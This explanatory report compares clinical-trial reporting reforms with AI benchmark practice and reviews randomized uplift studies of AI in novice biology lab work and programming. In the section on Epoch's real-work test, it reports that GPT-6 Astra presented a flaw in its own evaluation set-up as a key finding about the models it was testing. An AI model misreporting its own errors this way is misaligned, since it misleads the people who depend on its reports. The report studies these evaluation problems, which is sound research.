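A doctor who read every article would have thought that 94% of the trials were positive, but by the FDA's count 51% were. The articles also overstated the drugs' advantage over a placebo by 32% overall, though the drugs still beat the placebo in the FDA's data. Turner and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had failed to submit the missing trials or the journals had turned them down.

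A negative trial can look positive in print if its authors leave out unfavorable outcomes or swap the primary outcome for a secondary one that came out better. According to *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, which covers 105 antidepressant trials, nobody could have detected these changes without the FDA's files. *Reporting bias in medical research* collects examples of reporting bias from 40 conditions and about 50 treatments, though a collection of known cases can't show how common the bias is.

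### Trials too small to find a benefit

Some published trials were too small to reliably detect a worthwhile benefit. *The importance of beta, the type II error and sample size* (Freiman et al., 1978) re-examined 71 randomized trials that had found no significant benefit. In 67 of them, there was more than a 10% chance of missing a treatment that improved results by a quarter, and in 50 there was the same risk of missing an improvement of half. Of the 71 trials, 36 came from *JAMA*, *The Lancet* and the *New England Journal of Medicine*, according to *Statistical power sample size and their reporting in RCTs* (Moher, 1994).

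Suppose 30% of patients die without a drug, and the drug cuts this by a quarter, to 22.5%. A trial with 50 patients in each group would find a statistically significant difference only about one time in seven. Researchers would need about 720 patients in each group to have a 90% chance of finding it. Yet many researchers in the 1970s took "no significant difference" to mean that the treatment didn't work. Freiman and colleagues concluded that many of the rejected treatments had not received a fair test.

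Small trials also make publication bias worse. Suppose a drug lowers deaths only from 15% to 13%, and researchers test it in many trials with 200 patients per group. In a trial that small, a difference has to reach about seven percentage points to be statistically significant. About one trial in 12 will find a benefit that large by luck. If journals publish only those trials, every article will report more than three times the true benefit.

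The remedy is to calculate, before a trial starts, how many patients it needs. According to *Recognition of the need for adequate numbers of observations in clinical trials*, more and more journals require authors to justify the number they chose.

### The CONSORT checklist

A published article may still leave out what readers need to judge the trial. Two groups proposed reporting standards in 1994, and their work led to CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials) in 1996. *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is the latest version. It lists 30 items to report and includes a diagram for showing how many patients entered each group, dropped out and were included in the analysis.

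Authors should state where and when they registered the trial, how they chose the number of patients, who generated the random sequence, how they concealed it, and exactly whom they blinded. They should specify the measurement and time point for each outcome, and disclose any important changes they made after the trial began. The 2025 revision added items on how researchers looked for harms, whether others can get the data, and whether patients received the treatment as planned.

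CONSORT is a standard for how researchers report a trial, not for how well they run it. Researchers who pinned the random allocation sequence to the ward noticeboard could still comply by reporting that they had done so, and readers would then know not to trust the result.

Hopewell and colleagues cite a review of 16,604 trials in which journals that endorsed CONSORT reported 25 of 27 items more completely than journals that didn't. But endorsing journals may have had stricter editors or more careful authors to begin with.

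In *Large Language Model Analysis of Reporting Quality of Randomized Clinical Trial Articles*, Srinivasan, Berkowitz and colleagues (2025) used an AI model to check 21,041 articles against the checklist. On average, articles included 27% of the items before 1990, when there was no checklist to follow, 34% in the 1990s and 57% after 2010. Across the whole period, 16% described how the researchers had concealed the next assignment, and 2% gave the location of the protocol, the trial's written plan. These figures are rough because human reviewers judged 81% of the model's assessments fully correct in a sample of 70 articles, and because the model read only the main article, though some researchers describe their methods elsewhere.

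### Registration

Unlike a checklist for articles, a registry can reveal trials that nobody wrote up, as long as researchers enter every trial before they know the result. The US government launched ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000, but researchers were slow to use it.

In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, which includes the leading general journals, announced that its members would stop publishing unregistered trials. Researchers starting a trial after July 1, 2005 had to register it before enrolling the first patient. Those with trials already under way had until September 2005 to register them, according to *The ICMJE and URM*. Registrations rose by 73% over five months in 2005.

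The editors did not apply their rule strictly. *Registration of randomized controlled trials in nursing journals* cites a study of 698 trials in five of the committee's founding journals. Authors gave a registration number for 96% of them but had registered only 60% before the trial began. Late registration gives much weaker protection, because researchers may already have seen some of the data when they name their outcomes. Compliance started much lower outside these journals. *Analysis of non-prospective trial registration in clinical trials submitted to The BMJ* cites a review in which the share of trials registered on time rose from 3% in 2009 to 21% in 2013. Later studies found rates of 59% in rheumatology and 69% in Switzerland.

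In 2007 Congress made registration a legal requirement for many drug and device trials, though not for Phase 1 drug trials. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* explains that researchers must register within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and post summary results within 12 months of the trial's main completion date. Both requirements apply even if no journal publishes the trial.

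Drug companies followed the law's requirements to register trials and post results when the trials supported an application to the FDA. *Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* covers trials of psychiatric and neurological drugs. Companies registered 64% of the 101 trials that predated the requirements and posted results for 10%. They registered all 41 later trials and posted results for each. Misleading publication also became rarer, though only six of the later trials had failed to show a benefit.

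Researchers not covered by the law did much worse. In October 2020, thirty British universities had still not posted results on ClinicalTrials.gov for 1,468 trials that were past the 12-month deadline, about 90% of those due. According to *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov*, the American law applied to only four of their trials. The universities may have published some of the other results in journals, but a doctor checking the registry would not have found them there.

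### Did the results become more honest?

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the antidepressant study with 30 trials of four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. The FDA judged 15 of the trials positive, and all 15 were published as positive. Of the other 15, seven (47%) were published and reported accurately, compared with 11% for the older drugs. Six were never published. The companies combined the remaining two in a single article that used a different statistical method and reported a benefit.

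Companies published all eight of the negative trials that have a registry number in the study's list, six of them accurately. They published only one of the seven negative trials without a number, and the other six are the study's six unpublished trials. This is what one would expect if registration improves reporting, but the numbers are small. Turner and colleagues also point out that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have improved reporting anyway.

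The change after registration looks larger in heart research. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 on, two (8%) did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

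Kaplan and Irvin suspect that some earlier researchers measured many outcomes and presented the most favorable as the main result. In 12 of the 25 later trials, researchers found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure other than the main one. Almost half of these trials might therefore have counted as successes if the researchers had been free to choose the main measure after seeing the results.

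However, Kaplan and Irvin do not claim that registration caused the fall. Eighteen of the 25 later trials began in the 1990s, before ClinicalTrials.gov opened, so registration could limit how those researchers presented their results but couldn't have influenced their original plans. Ordinary heart care had also improved, which left less for a new treatment to add, and the institute had become more involved in designing the trials.

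The fall also appears among trials whose main outcome was illness or death, where roughly 7 of 14 were positive before 2000 and 1 of 21 afterwards. The earlier trials relied more on surrogate endpoints such as blood pressure or artery width, which are often easier to improve than survival, but this explains little of the fall.

### Switched outcomes

Researchers who measure enough outcomes will probably find one that looks significant by chance, just as they will if they test enough subgroups. A registry entry lets others check whether an article reports the outcomes the researchers originally chose, but it only helps if someone compares the two.

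*COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) checked all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. It compared each article with the trial's protocol or, if no pre-trial protocol was public, with the registry entry. The articles correctly reported 76% of the planned primary outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 outcomes per trial without declaring them as new.

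CONSORT's organizers listed all five journals as endorsers. The team sent the journals letters about 58 of the 67 trials, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* printed 16 of 20, after an average delay of 150 days. The *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* posted every letter they received online.

The *New England Journal* replied that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT, and that any reader could compare an article with the registration. The team had found that this comparison took one to seven hours per trial. The *New England Journal* and *JAMA*, which both rejected all the letters, said they lacked space to report every planned outcome, although their articles reported unplanned ones. *JAMA* considered errors in registry entries more a matter for the people who run the registries.

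The editors of *Annals* argued, correctly, that a planned outcome can turn out to be a poor choice and that pre-specification is "not an altar at which to worship." CONSORT allows for this by letting researchers change outcomes as long as they disclose the change.

Goldacre and colleagues found departures from the plan in 58 of the 67 trials, but they did not judge whether these altered a trial's conclusions, so the count doesn't show how many trials were misleading. The *New England Journal*, despite its resistance, had the best record on primary outcomes, with 96% correctly reported. But switching outcomes can be harmful. Goldacre and colleagues cite an earlier review in which a median of 31% of trials had a discrepancy in a primary outcome. In the studies that examined the effect of switching, it favored statistically significant results in about half the trials.

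Posting results in a registry hasn't solved the problem either. In *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications* (2020), Talebi, Redberg and Ross looked at Phase 3 trials in high-impact journals from 2016 and 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result in the article differed from the one in the registry.

### Checklists with and without enforcement

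Researchers have tested ways of getting authors to follow reporting checklists in trials that randomized manuscripts instead of patients. *A randomised controlled trial of an Intervention to Improve Compliance* (Hair, Macleod and colleagues, 2019) studied 1,689 reports of animal experiments submitted to *PLOS ONE*. The journal asked half of the authors to fill in a checklist, but nobody compared the completed checklists with the manuscripts. No accepted paper in either group met every requirement. That was a very high bar, but reporting also improved on only one of the 38 individual items, the description of how the animals were kept.

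Reminding reviewers did not help much either. *Reminding Peer Reviewers of Reporting Guideline Items to Improve Completeness* (Speich, Mann and colleagues, 2023) describes two trials in which journals emailed some reviewers a list of ten important items to check. Published articles about trial results covered 69% of the items adequately when reviewers were reminded and 67% when they were not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For published trial protocols, the figure was 46% in both groups.

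Having a specialist check manuscripts worked better. In Blanco, Schroter and colleagues (2020), *Effect of an editorial intervention to improve the completeness of reporting*, a researcher who knew CONSORT well checked 12 manuscripts against eight of its items and asked the authors for specific changes. The revised manuscripts covered an average of 7.0 items, compared with 5.7 for 12 manuscripts that had only the usual review. The trial was small, and a quarter of the scores were estimates for manuscripts that the journal had rejected. Hair and colleagues also cite a non-randomized comparison in which reporting improved at ten *Nature* journals after they made a checklist compulsory at revision.

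Reporting checklists therefore seem to change little when nobody compares them with the manuscript, and voluntary reporting standards in AI may have the same problem. Checking can help, but it takes time. The specialist at *BMJ Open* spent an average of 87 minutes on each manuscript and covered only eight items.

The 2007 law also went unenforced. By about 2021, more than $5 billion in potential fines had built up, and Turner and colleagues blame a lack of political will for the failure to collect them. Drug companies still registered and posted results for all 41 later trials behind psychiatric and neurological approvals. They may have worried more about annoying the agency that would decide on their next drug than about being fined.

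## Do AI benchmarks measure what they claim to measure?

Even a fully reported study can mislead if researchers measured the wrong thing, as they did when they judged heart-rhythm drugs by their effect on extra heartbeats. A benchmark score is also a surrogate measure, because nobody can directly observe an ability such as reasoning. How much the score means depends on the test's construct validity (how well it measures the ability it is meant to measure) and on how much of the result comes from luck or the way evaluators ran the test.

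### From an ability to a score

GSM8K is a widely used benchmark of grade-school math word problems. A problem of this kind might ask how much Maya pays for 30 pens if they come in packs of six for $4. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) breaks a benchmark down into an ability, a task, a scoring rule and a conclusion. For GSM8K, the ability is multi-step mathematical reasoning, and the task is to give a short answer to each problem. The scoring rule counts an answer as right only if it exactly matches the stored one, which here would be $20. People then conclude that a model with a higher score reasons better.

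That conclusion could be wrong for several reasons. A model that correctly works out that Maya needs five packs but then multiplies badly gets no credit for its reasoning. Another model may reach $20 by a faulty method or reproduce the answer from its training data. GSM8K's creators recognized the problem with arithmetic and gave their own model a calculator. But the calculator isn't part of the benchmark, so another team could test the same model without one and get a lower score. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with an expression, such as 30 ÷ 6 × 4, and having the scoring program calculate the result.

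They consider GSM8K a generally valid test of grade-school math, but want more clarity when people treat its scores as evidence of logical reasoning, a broader conclusion for which the scores may be poor evidence.

### A review of 445 benchmarks

Bean and colleagues also examined how researchers build benchmarks. They started with 46,114 papers published at six leading AI conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search left 2,189, and an AI model screened those down to 522. Twenty-nine experts read these and kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The table shows how many followed some basic practices.

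| Practice | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability being tested | 78% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others for similar abilities | 35% |
| Compared models with a human baseline | 32% |
| Chose at least some questions at random | 17% |
| Used error estimates or statistical tests to compare results | 16% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

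Nearly half of the definitions counted in the first figure were contested, which makes that figure less reassuring. Researchers who test models for "harmlessness," for example, don't agree on what the word covers. Many benchmarks also reuse questions from older benchmarks or human exams, which were written for another purpose. An exam that bans calculators uses numbers that make the arithmetic easy, so a model's score on it doesn't predict how the model will handle larger numbers.

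When psychologists can't observe what a test measures, they can check the test by comparing its scores with scores on other tests. The scores should rise and fall together if the tests measure the same ability, but not if they measure unrelated abilities. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts this check to 56 AI benchmarks. The check is often hard to apply because only about a third of the papers in the 2025 review compared their benchmark with similar ones.

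The review's percentages are rough, because when two reviewers read the same 46 papers, their agreement averaged only 0.52 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that AI companies released without submitting them to a conference. It recorded what researchers wrote, so a benchmark could be valid even if its creators never defended its validity in print.

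### How much of a difference is luck?

A benchmark's questions are a sample of all the questions its creators could have asked, and another sample would give a somewhat different score. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one sample to another. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n).

Suppose one model scores 80% on 200 questions and another scores 84%. The standard errors are 2.8 and 2.6 percentage points. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 3.8 points, so the second model's four-point lead is about one standard error. Two equally good models would differ by at least that much about 30% of the time. Evaluators would need roughly 700 questions for a four-point lead to be statistically significant. As with the small drug trials of the 1970s, the lack of a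 significant difference doesn't show that the two models are equally good.

That calculation treats the two models as if they had answered separate sets of questions. They usually answer the same ones, so evaluators can learn more by comparing them question by question. Questions that both models get right, or both get wrong, don't help evaluators tell which is better. The table shows two ways the scores of 80% and 84% could arise.

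| | The models mostly fail the same questions | The models often fail different questions |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 158 | 138 |
| Only the first model right | 2 | 22 |
| Only the second model right | 10 | 30 |
| Both wrong | 30 | 10 |
| Chance of so uneven a split if the models are equally good | 4% | 33% |

The second model is probably better in the first case, but its lead in the second case could easily be luck. Readers can't tell which case applies unless evaluators publish the results for each question, or at least the standard error of the difference.

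A score is less certain than the formula suggests when questions are related. Suppose the 200 questions are about 40 passages of text, with five questions on each. A model that misunderstands a passage may get all five wrong. In the extreme case, where it always gets all five right or all five wrong, the test effectively has only 40 independent questions, and the standard error of an 80% score rises from 2.8 to 6.3 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) explains how to apply statistical methods to AI evaluations, for researchers with some training in statistics.

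Models also give different answers to the same question on different days. The research group Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, a math benchmark whose hardest level, Tier 4, has research-level problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 problems when Epoch tested it through a web app and six in Epoch's usual set-up, but only four of the solved problems were the same in both runs.

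The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has begun to publish guidance on such questions. Its report NIST AI 800-3 distinguishes a model's accuracy on a benchmark's questions from its accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. The two need different calculations, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Running the same 200 questions many times gives a precise answer about those 200, but it can't show whether they were typical. NIST tested a statistical method that estimates variation both between runs and between questions. Across 22 models and three benchmarks, it often measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques do. But no formula can make up for a badly chosen sample, and few benchmark creators choose their questions at random.

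A second document, NIST AI 800-2, gives voluntary guidance on how to run a benchmark. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST asked for comments on a draft by March 31, 2026, and said that consistent practices were "only beginning to emerge." Neither NIST's statistics nor careful test procedures can settle what a score means. The 2026 guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science explicitly leaves out the interpretation of results.

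### Contamination

Contamination occurs when a test's questions or answers appear in a model's training data, so that the model can reproduce a memorized solution instead of working it out. This can happen by accident, because training data includes much of the public internet. Even if developers filter out the questions, they may gradually fit their models to a popular benchmark by keeping whichever training methods raise scores on it.

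Evaluators can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind. ExploitBench tests whether a model can exploit security flaws in software. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an analysis on a company blog, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on it, but 39% on a version rebuilt without historical flaws. Memory of well-known flaws may explain much of the drop. But the new tasks may also be harder, and evaluators can't separate the two explanations without knowing how hard each version is for a model that has seen neither.

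FrontierMath allows a cleaner check, because Epoch has kept some problems and solutions secret from OpenAI, which funded the benchmark. OpenAI had 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, along with their solutions. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of those and 55% of the ones OpenAI had never seen, the opposite of what contamination would produce. On the easier tiers, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Neither difference was statistically significant. With so few secret problems, this check could miss a moderate amount of contamination, but it gives no sign that OpenAI's access inflated the scores.

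Keeping questions secret is the most direct protection. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, NIST started a program in 2026 that tests models on data they haven't seen, beginning with models that interpret images as well as text. However, outsiders can't check secret questions for mistakes.

### Weak elicitation

The same model can get very different scores depending on the software around it, which evaluators call a harness. ARC-AGI-3 tests interactive reasoning over a series of steps. MindStudio's *GPT-6 Astra Benchmarks* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the test's standard interface and 99.9% with a different harness that kept the model's reasoning from one step to the next.

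The higher score may be a better guide to what users get, if the products they use also preserve the model's reasoning. But MindStudio points out that OpenAI's launch chart compared it with the scores of older models tested without the same help. This is like a drug trial in which only the treated patients get good nursing. The chart can't show how much of the improvement came from the new model.

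Elicitation also costs money. In October 2026, First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, gave five AI systems ten problems and 24 hours. GPT-6 Astra on its own solved seven for $36, while ProofCouncil, a harness built on Astra, solved nine for $1,888. With only ten problems, the two extra solutions could be luck, but reviewers also found the harness's citations adequate in seven answers, compared with four for Astra alone. A safety evaluator who tests only the $36 version may therefore underestimate what someone with more money can get from the same model.

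### Models as graders

A program can check whether an answer is $20, but it can't reliably check whether two differently worded explanations mean the same thing. Language models are the best automatic tools for that, so 17% of the benchmarks in the 2025 review used one to grade at least some answers, which means evaluators relied on the kind of system they were trying to test.

Models can grade fairly accurately when the questions are simple. When Bean and colleagues used a model to screen papers for their review, they compared its decisions with human ones on 50 papers. It scored 84% on a measure that penalizes both wrongly keeping and wrongly dropping papers. Judging quality is harder, because even human graders disagree about it. Bean and colleagues advise evaluators to account for how much such ratings vary instead of reducing them to a single figure.

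Medicine dealt with assessor bias by hiding which treatment each patient had received, and First Proof similarly removed the names of the AI systems from their solutions. Hiding names may not be enough when the grader is a model, because it could still give higher scores to solutions written in its own style. First Proof instead brought 30 human experts together for two days to grade at most 50 solutions, which few benchmark creators could do for every new model.

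### How quickly do tests expire?

A benchmark is saturated when the best models get nearly everything right, so it can no longer show which of them is better. Epoch created FrontierMath in 2024 because older math benchmarks were saturated, and added Tier 4 in July 2025. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of Tier 4's 50 problems, each based on a research project of perhaps several weeks. At launch the best model scored about 5%, and all models together had solved three problems. Epoch suggested on its website that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

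In September 2026, 14 months after the launch, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It also solved the one problem no AI had solved before, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), a report from the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 90.2%, but the test is so small that the gap is only about three problems.

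The launch score comes from an earlier version of the test than these two. OpenAI had noticed more mistakes in the problems than it expected. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the benchmark's problems, and that most of these flags seemed correct. After mathematicians checked them, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) recorded 12 corrected problems and seven removed ones, which left 43. Models may therefore have lost points for correct answers for almost a year. But the corrections explain little of the rise. Even if Epoch had counted only the 31 problems it later left unchanged, the three solved at launch would have given a score of at most 10%.

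Tier 4 also had a weakness in construct validity. A program checks only the final answer, so a model could sometimes find the right number by a computational shortcut instead of the mathematics the author intended. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said that earlier AI systems had looked for such shortcuts, while Astra's solution was quite close to his own.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom), the next test in the series, uses 68 problems that mathematicians had not solved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the other four models solved none. Mathematicians want correct proofs, so the test doesn't rely on a surrogate. The drawback is that a model may find a solution in the existing literature that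 the organizers missed.

### Epoch AI's test on real work

Most paid work has no single right answer for a program to check. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye tested models on tasks that Epoch's staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research. For each task, they listed what they would expect from an employee and counted how much of the list a model's work satisfied. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each averaged 65%.

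Epoch would have rejected or revised all of this work if an employee had submitted it. The same results could therefore count as 65% or as zero, depending on whether the scoring rule gives partial credit. The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding than on work that required judgment. In one pilot experiment, Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. Astra then presented this flaw in its own set-up as a key finding about the models.

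Hong and colleagues removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one try and Epoch had begun to automate it. Dropping tasks once models master them keeps a test difficult, but it also makes the average understate how much of Epoch's work AI can do.

An index that combines the results of many benchmarks can hide large differences between models. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch graded six models by hand in November and that none met its standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 finished 17 points ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra, although the two were nearly equal on Epoch's index. In the previous generation, GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 by two points overall, at 166 to 164, but trailed it by three points on software, according to Lee in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*.

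Hong's ranking may not hold for other kinds of work either, because all the tasks came from one research organization. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and biology. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, though, like Hong, they found it weak at software engineering. An employer choosing between the models would have to test both on its own work.

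Tests on real work can also show rapid progress. The Remote Labor Index gives AI systems freelance projects, such as architectural drawings and animation, and human judges compare the results with the work of a paid professional. When the index was new, the best system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 did so on 15.8%, partly because of a better harness. But the AI does each project alone, whereas many people use AI as an assistant and correct its mistakes as they go.

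## What have randomized trials of AI found that benchmarks did not?

A benchmark tests a model on its own, while an uplift study measures how much the model helps people. By 2026 researchers had run randomized uplift studies with laboratory beginners, programmers, members of the public and schoolchildren. In several of these trials, AI helped much less than experts had expected from its test scores.

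### Beginners in a biology laboratory

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR, a research group that tests AI models. The result raised fears that AI could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus, although answering questions about laboratory work is different from doing it.

Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested the difference that summer with help from METR. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. For eight weeks, 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked in a laboratory near Boston. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had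 their safety filters switched off.

Participants attempted five tasks that resemble stages in building a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked alone, without instructions, and had to figure out which materials and equipment they needed. For safety, the virus they tried to produce can't reproduce by itself.

The trial had most of the protections that medicine took two centuries to develop. The researchers registered it before it began and named one main outcome, the share of people who completed all three core tasks. An independent statistician assigned the groups using a public source of random numbers, and staff could not see the list of assignments. Participants knew whether they had AI, but they submitted their samples under secret codes so that graders could not tell which group a sample came from. The researchers lowered the passing standard for one task after the trial, but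 they did so before learning who was in which group, and they disclosed the change.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The table combines the researchers' estimates with success rates from Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

| Task | With AI | Internet only | Difference in percentage points (95% interval) |
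|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5% | 7% | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) |
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The difference in growing cells came closest, and the AI group also succeeded at this task about six days sooner on average. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, 80% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 63% of those without it, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers compared several tasks in two sets of participants, so one significant result could be luck.

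### What does a non-significant result rule out?

The interval for the main outcome runs from a loss of about ten percentage points to a gain of about seven, so the trial is good evidence against the large benefit many experts had predicted. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) surveyed 77 people before the results were known, including experts and superforecasters, who are people with a record of accurate predictions.

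| Group | Median forecast, internet only | Median forecast, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about laboratory work but made the worst predictions, mainly because they greatly overestimated what beginners could do. The groups were small, so this ranking is uncertain.

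The trial rules out much less in relative terms. The data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate by three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to about 12%. It would have needed more than 350 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling. Many drug trials of the 1970s also had too little chance of detecting a real effect.

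Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI were also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. A small benefit therefore seems likelier than none. But the researchers chose this model after seeing the results, and someone who gets stuck at one step also misses the later ones, so the results at the 21 steps are not independent.

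The result changed some experts' minds about the danger. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters how likely it was that people would cause a major disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose. After learning the trial's results, 26 of 65 forecasters lowered their estimates, nine raised them and 30 did not change them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

### Why the benchmark was a poor guide

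The virology benchmark compared a model with experts, while the trial compared beginners who had AI with beginners who had a search engine. A model can answer virology questions better than any virologist and still add little to what a determined beginner can find online. So even a benchmark with good construct validity would not have measured how much more AI helps beginners than a search engine does.

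Beginners also struggled to get the best answers the models could give. An expert can ask a precise question and spot a wrong answer, but a beginner often can't do either. In the DNA task, the models frequently suggested the wrong materials. People with AI asked for materials sooner, but were no quicker to ask for the right ones. Some of the work also depended on physical technique, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any AI model. Over the eight weeks, people with AI grew less convinced that it helped them, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

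More practice with AI might have helped. Participants had only four hours of training in using it, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photo for a model to examine. However, those who used AI more did not do significantly better at growing cells.

The models also changed during the eight-week trial. METR counts four frontier models that companies launched in that time. Participants got GPT-5 about two weeks before the end and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last week, so the AI group did not receive a fixed treatment. The paper appeared in February 2026, six months after the trial ended. Its results apply to mid-2025 models and don't measure how much a beginner would gain from the much stronger models of late 2026.

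### Programmers who felt faster

METR had already found a gap between expectations and results in its own trial of experienced programmers. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. They listed 246 real tasks, such as fixing bugs, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because each programmer worked under both conditions, differences in skill affected the results less than they would have if the researchers had randomized programmers instead of tasks.

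Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. The programmers had expected AI to shorten their work by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had made them 20% faster. Economics experts had predicted that AI would shorten the work by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

Like the doctors who believed in bloodletting, the programmers had no comparison that could show them they were wrong. Someone who finishes a task with AI never sees how long it would have taken without it. One weakness of the trial is that the programmers reported their own times and knew when they were using AI. But if their expectations had distorted those reports, AI should have looked faster than it was, so this probably doesn't explain the result.

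Earlier trials had found that AI sped programmers up. In one, people built a simple web server 56% faster with AI. But most programming is unlike that task, and the model had probably seen many similar programs in training. So a randomized trial can mislead in the same way as a benchmark if the researchers choose an unrealistic task.

Becker and colleagues used surveys and 143 hours of screen recordings to look for reasons for the slowdown. The programmers knew their projects so well that AI had little to add. The projects were also large, averaging over a million lines of code. Programmers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions and spent 9% of their time checking and cleaning up its work. Early evidence from METR suggested that AI agents could often write the central part of a change but left out the tests and documentation these projects required. A benchmark that checks only whether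 code runs would not detect these omissions.

The trial does not show that AI slowed down programmers in general, even in early 2025. AI may have helped people who were starting a small project or working on unfamiliar code.

### When people refuse to work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the original programmers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new programmers took 4% less time, with a confidence interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable.

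The main problem was that many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI. Some refused to join, and between 30% and 50% of those who did join said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One programmer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave people less reason to take part. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks for which AI was most useful, and underestimated its benefit.

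The first trial may have had a milder form of this problem. One participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he had not submitted tasks that seemed too important or daunting to attempt without AI.

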